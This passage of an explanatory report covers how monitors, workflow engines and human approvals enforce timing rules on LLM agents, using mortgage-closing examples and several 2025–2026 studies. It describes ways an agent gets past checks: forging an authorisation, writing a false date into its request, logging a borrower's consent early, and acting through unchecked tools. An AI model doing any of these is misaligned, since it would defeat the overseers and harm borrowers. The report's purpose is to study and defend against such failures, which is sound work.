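A second judge, GPT-4.1, also rated conversations with the whole procedure in the prompt as more successful, accurate and consistent than orchestrated ones. Orchestration was cheaper because it did not repeat the whole procedure in every call.

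The LangGraph version probably differs from Balaji and colleagues' design mainly in how the software chose the next step. A separate model call read the conversation and chose the branch. If it misclassified an insurance claim at the start, every later step was wrong. In Balaji and colleagues' design, code chose the next step from definite values, such as a risk level returned by a tool. The stronger model in the LangGraph study may also have needed less guidance.

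The LangGraph study tested only conversations, without tools that change external state, and the judges graded overall quality. It therefore does not show that a prompt would prevent a loan from closing early, and Dennis and colleagues accept that orchestration may still help with tools and external state. But it is good evidence against an engine that splits up a conversation and has a model choose every branch.

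#### The same rules in the prompt

A fixed workflow might do better simply because its designer has put more knowledge into it. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this at Alibaba in *Blueprint First, Model Second*. Their travel planner is ordinary code that calls a model for limited tasks, such as choosing a restaurant. The code removes restaurants it has already used from the model's options. On 1,000 test requests, 35.6 percent of the planner's plans met every requirement, compared with 18 percent for the best rival system.

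The researchers then added all of the workflow's rules to the rivals' prompts and repeated the test on 100 requests. The workflow scored 37.2 and the best rival 24.5, so knowing the rules explained only part of the gap. The paper defines these scores as the average share of requirements met, but its main results imply that the workflow would score about 71 on that measure, so the scores may be pass rates instead. The workflow did slightly worse than the best rival on requirements that users stated themselves, such as a budget, because its code concentrated on unstated ones.

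Alibaba also uses the method to diagnose servers that run out of memory. One diagnostic command pauses the server, so staff must first take the server out of service. The workflow does not run the command until they have done so. There were about six violations per quarter before the company added this check and none afterward. This before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out other causes, but a transition in the workflow can enforce this kind of rule.

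#### Costs over time

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud network team turns repeated agent behaviour into fixed workflows. An agent investigates each new kind of incident freely. After at least 10 successful runs with mostly the same sequence of actions, the system fixes the steps and uses the model only to interpret information. After 50 more successful runs and a human review, it can remove the model altogether.

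Over eight months, the share of incidents handled without a model rose from zero to 45 percent, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent while the number of incidents doubled. A run in which the model chooses the steps uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a run with every step fixed in advance uses none. The savings depend on incidents recurring. There was also no control group, and other changes may have contributed.

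### Cases the designer did not foresee

Fixed processes are commonly criticized as brittle. Shi and colleagues give the example of a patient who interrupts a booking to ask about an illness and then wants to continue. A process that spells out every path needs an extra one for this detour at every step where it might happen. *StateGate* adds that fixed workflows conflict with tasks in which the agent is supposed to discover its own approach. Qiu and colleagues found this limit in simulated science experiments, where both their fixed procedure and the unconstrained agent failed on the plant growth and genetics tasks, which require discovery.

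One option is for the workflow engine to fix only the steps whose order is binding. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto, distinguishes automation, which follows fixed rules, from autonomy, in which agents adapt to the situation within the constraints of the process. For the mortgage, the law requires the estimate to come before the fee and the disclosure before the closing. The lender can let the model choose whether the appraisal or the employment check comes first, since the law doesn't set that order.

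FlowAgent works this way, and Shi and colleagues tested it with users who changed their minds, skipped ahead or avoided questions. On the researchers' own business procedures, GPT-4o with FlowAgent succeeded in 32 percent of these sessions, compared with 18 percent for the best free agent. In ordinary sessions, the figures were 68 and 63 percent. Preconditions therefore did not make the agent less flexible than a free one, but it still failed in about two thirds of the difficult sessions. The study did not test a fully fixed process, so it does not measure how much flexibility one would lose.

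The hard checks that block unavailable steps may have contributed little to FlowAgent's success rate. In a separate test on the same procedures, removing them lowered success from 57 to 56 percent, and removing the advance warnings about unavailable steps as well lowered it to 44 percent. An engine can thus prevent many failed attempts by showing the model which steps are available, and the hard checks block any unavailable steps the model still tries.

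Another solution is to have the workflow hand work to a model or a person when its assumptions fail. In Malik's system, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed workflow could no longer read it. The system returned that step to a model, then restored the fixed version after a series of clean runs. Alibaba's workflow for crashes in an Android app passes a case to a person when it cannot match the crash to a part of the code. False reports fell from about 30 percent to 8 percent, partly because the model no longer had to guess.

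A workflow engine can reasonably return a step to a model when the information is hard to interpret, but this should not let the model skip a binding step. If a borrower facing foreclosure asks to waive the three-day wait, a process that doesn't allow waivers could delay the closing until the borrower loses the house. The lender needs a way to send the request to a person who can review the borrower's statement and end the wait early.

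## What has to be trusted for enforcement to hold?

A lender can write the three-day rule correctly, have a monitor or a workflow engine apply it, and still close a loan on the second day. Every enforcement method depends on four conditions that the rule itself cannot guarantee:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Every action that matters passes through the check | The lender checks the closing tool, but a second, unchecked tool can also close a loan |
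| The clock is outside the agent's reach | The agent writes the date into its own request, and on Wednesday it writes Thursday |
| Recorded events are authentic | The agent records the borrower's acknowledgement before the borrower has replied |
| The rule still holds when the action takes effect | The monitor allows the closing at 10:00, the lender adds a prepayment penalty at 10:01, and the loan closes at 10:02 |

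In their medical-evacuation simulation, Kekatos and colleagues found that three tools could produce a forbidden result without passing the check, and that the agent could supply an authorisation that only someone else should give. The rules were correct in both cases. The researchers discovered these gaps only after finishing the rest of their evaluation and had to repeat all their measurements.

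### Covering every action

The first condition is that every access to a protected object must pass through the check that governs it. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. It holds only if the agent has no other way to act. "The agent" here includes the model, the code that runs it, and any process that either starts.

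A formula describes events, not the tools that can cause them, so it cannot show that every such tool is checked. Kekatos and colleagues found their three unchecked tools through three separate accidents, so they added a test that attempts a forbidden placement with every tool that can place a casualty record and requires each attempt to be refused. A lender could run the same kind of test on every tool that can change a loan's status, and repeat it whenever someone adds a tool.

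According to *ZeroGate* (2026), the check must also cover retries, background jobs and any other credentials the agent could use. To test this, an operator can call the protected service directly with the agent's credentials, and can switch off the check to confirm that the action fails. A trial in log-only mode can reveal missing connections, but it cannot show that the check would have prevented anything.

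### Keeping the clock out of reach

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes MasuGate, a research prototype that takes the time from the system that carries out the action, never from the caller. If an action needs a person's approval, MasuGate reads the clock again when the answer arrives. Otherwise, a market price that was 20 seconds old when the action was requested would still count as fresh if the approval came an hour later.

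A clock that the agent cannot touch may still be slightly wrong. If it runs fast, a waiting period ends too early. If it runs slow, a proactive enforcer acts too late. Suppose the clock is never wrong by more than ε. These two margins are then safe:

- Allow an action that must wait until time e only when the clock shows e + ε or later.
- Complete an action that is due by time D while the clock still shows D − ε or earlier.

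The mortgage rules count whole days, so an error of a few minutes matters only around midnight. It matters much more for a rule that measures seconds.

### Authentic events

Kekatos and colleagues fixed the forged authorisation problem by making the monitor record who caused each event and accept an authorisation only if it comes from someone other than the agent. In their tests, the forged authorisation had satisfied the time rule, but a separate check on where records may go had still refused the forbidden action. They had not planned this second defence, and they did not test other kinds of forged evidence.

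For a mortgage, the borrower's acknowledgement should therefore come from the borrower's own login on the lender's website, not from the agent's summary of a conversation. Agent-C's record of a customer's consent lacks this safeguard.

A monitor that checks only where a fact came from has to trust that the source is accurate. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that lets an agent send a report only to an address from a designated directory. If someone has tampered with the directory, the report goes to the wrong person even though the monitor applies its rule correctly.

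### Between the check and the effect

A time-of-check to time-of-use problem occurs when something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks that each needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent looked something up and later relied on the result, although the information could have changed in the meantime.

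Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans barely helped, reducing their number from 55 to 53. Combining the lookup and the action into one tool worked better. In the one environment where the researchers timed this separately, it cut the average gap between them from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before writing the second call.

Human approval can stretch the gap between check and action to hours or days. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and an agent asks a person to approve a transfer of 1 credit. While the request waits, another transfer uses the last credit. If the approval then releases the first transfer, the team has spent 11 credits, even though that transfer was within the limit when the agent asked.

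The software can repeat the whole check when the approval arrives, or it can reserve the credit when the agent makes the request. Repeating the check may force it to refuse a request that a person has just approved. Reserving the credit avoids this, but nobody else can use the credit in the meantime.

The final check and the effect must also form a single step. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, 256 operations competed for a budget with room for 50. A program that checked the budget and acted in separate steps let through about 79. MasuGate, which protects the budget from the check until the effect, let through exactly 50. Two older methods also let through exactly 50: locking the whole system during each operation, and writing the rule into the tool's own database code. Unlike the second method, MasuGate lets staff change a rule without rewriting the tool.

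Even a last-moment check fails if it tests the wrong fact. In an experiment from *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one session read a file and asked for approval to change it. Before the approval took effect, a second session saved a newer version. The software confirmed that the approval was still valid for the same user, file and operation, but not that the file was unchanged, so it overwrote the newer version. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) instead ties each approval to the current state of the task. If a manager approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid.

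A loan closing happens partly outside the lender's database, so one database transaction cannot cover it. The loan system could instead lock the terms from the final check until the closing succeeds or fails.

Orders to stop can also come too late. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, any other action the agent had started in the same step went ahead during the pause. Suppose an agent asks for permission to close a loan and, in the same step, emails the borrower that the loan has closed. The loan officer can reject the closing, but the email has already gone out.

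Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, one of the five. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 later actions did. The workflow engine Temporal behaved similarly, although it isn't documented to pause other branches while one waits.

How often this matters depends on the model and the task. On tasks that Khan wrote to make the combination possible, GPT-4o proposed it in 14 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. On the more natural tasks of τ-bench, models made their changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is a separate program that holds back every action during the pause and adds about a millisecond per change.

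Several frameworks also let a tool finish after the framework has reported it as cancelled or timed out. When a workflow engine switches to a fallback at 4:50 p.m., the agent's own attempt may therefore still be running, so the mail system needs to reject a second Loan Estimate for the same application.

### After a refusal

With the gaps in their simulation closed, Kekatos and colleagues measured how often a monitored agent could still do its job. In each of 400 episodes, the agent had to deliver a casualty's record to a medical facility as part of an urgent evacuation. The agent in this test was a simple planning program, not a language model, and did not know the rules on releasing records. After a refusal, it used the monitor's explanation to try another facility or seek a missing authorisation.

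| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Episodes in which the record arrived | 100% | 85% |

The monitor refused at least one call in 308 episodes, and 248 of these (80.5 percent) still ended in a compliant delivery. Refusals added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. In the other 60 episodes, the planner could not reach any permitted facility, so not delivering the record was the correct outcome.

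The planner thus recovered whenever a permitted route existed, so the figure of four in five mainly reflects how often the researchers provided one. Language models that stall after a refusal may do worse. Kekatos and colleagues also ran a small test with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which reached a forbidden result in 7 of 24 episodes without the monitor and in none of 24 with it. However, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode even when no malicious instructions had been planted.

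### Order among several agents

A single trace puts all events in one order. But when several agents work in parallel and send each other messages, an agent can have to decide without knowing about an event that comes earlier in the combined log.

Suppose one agent reviews loan files and another closes loans. The reviewer approves a loan, notices a mistake and withdraws the approval, but the second message is slow:

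| Time | Event | Reviewer's events known to the closing agent | Does the approval stand, on that information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reviewer approves the loan | 0 | No |
| 10:01 | Reviewer sends the approval | 0 | No |
| 10:02 | Closing agent receives the approval | 2 | Yes |
| 10:04 | Reviewer withdraws the approval | 2 | Yes |
| 10:05 | Reviewer sends the withdrawal | 2 | Yes |
| 10:06 | Closing agent decides to close | 2 | Yes |
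| 10:08 | Closing agent receives the withdrawal | 4 | No |

The closing agent had no information about the withdrawal. But the combined log shows the withdrawal two minutes before the decision, so anyone who reads the log afterwards may conclude that the agent ignored it.

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, presents a language for rules that refer only to what the deciding agent could know. For this example, the closing agent's rule could be:

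`@Reviewer(¬withdrawn since approved) ∧ @Reviewer.version = version`

The first part requires that, as of the reviewer's latest event known to the closing agent, the reviewer has given an approval and not withdrawn it since. The second part requires that the approval be for the same version of the loan terms that the closing agent has.

Each agent evaluates such rules using a vector clock, which is a list of how many events it has a record of from every agent. Every message carries the sender's list and the current truth values of the parts of the rule. The receiver keeps whichever information has the higher count, so an old message that arrives late cannot replace newer information. The withdrawal is the reviewer's third event, but at 10:06 the closing agent's count for the reviewer is 2. The closing agent has no record of the withdrawal yet, so it still evaluates the rule as true.

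Bollig proved that each agent's local result always matches the rule's definition, and checked the proof by computer. In a code-review workflow with four participants, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

This logic makes the closing agent's decision well defined, but it does not stop the loan from closing on a withdrawn approval. That may be acceptable for a reversible software change. For a loan, keeping approvals in one shared record and checking that record as part of the closing is safer. The two agents then have to wait for the shared system and cannot close loans while it is down. Bollig's logic also has no operators for durations, so a waiting period would still need a separately calculated date.

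### What an approval proves

A monitor can prove that a required approval came before the action, but not that the reviewer considered the matter at all. Shivakumar and colleagues note that their monitor checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it up, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

People approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most prompts concern safe commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

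A controlled experiment on the same page is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

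The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. That check missed 116 dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also screens for dangerous commands and doesn't determine whether a legal waiting period has ended.

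Human review can also fail in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Some probably reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they found a danger, so this is only weak evidence that reviewing plans is safer.

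#### Scoped, single-use and delayed approvals

A scoped approval covers a whole category of actions, so that people have fewer prompts to answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

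The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this did not make people better at judging the prompts that remained. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. The rules themselves caused little of the harm. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

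An operator might also let software learn from earlier approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

A single-use approval covers one exact action and expires once the agent uses it. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, an agent with permission to send a particular report cannot edit the report first or send it twice. A failed attempt also uses up the approval, so a retry needs a new one. Limiting approval to one exact action solves the problem in Amazon's trading example, where approval to buy one stock could cover the purchase of another. But it adds prompts, and approvers may pay less attention to each one.

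If an approval arrives after a delay, the software has to repeat the check or hold a reservation, as in Peng and Wu's example. Either measure protects against changes in the facts but doesn't affect how carefully the person decides. A system could also impose a delay, for instance by disabling the "approve" button for a minute, but none of these studies tested whether this makes people consider a request more carefully.

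A lender can at least measure how attentive its own reviewers are with a version of Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally add a harmless test request to the queue, such as a closing dated one day too early, and count how many loan officers reject it.
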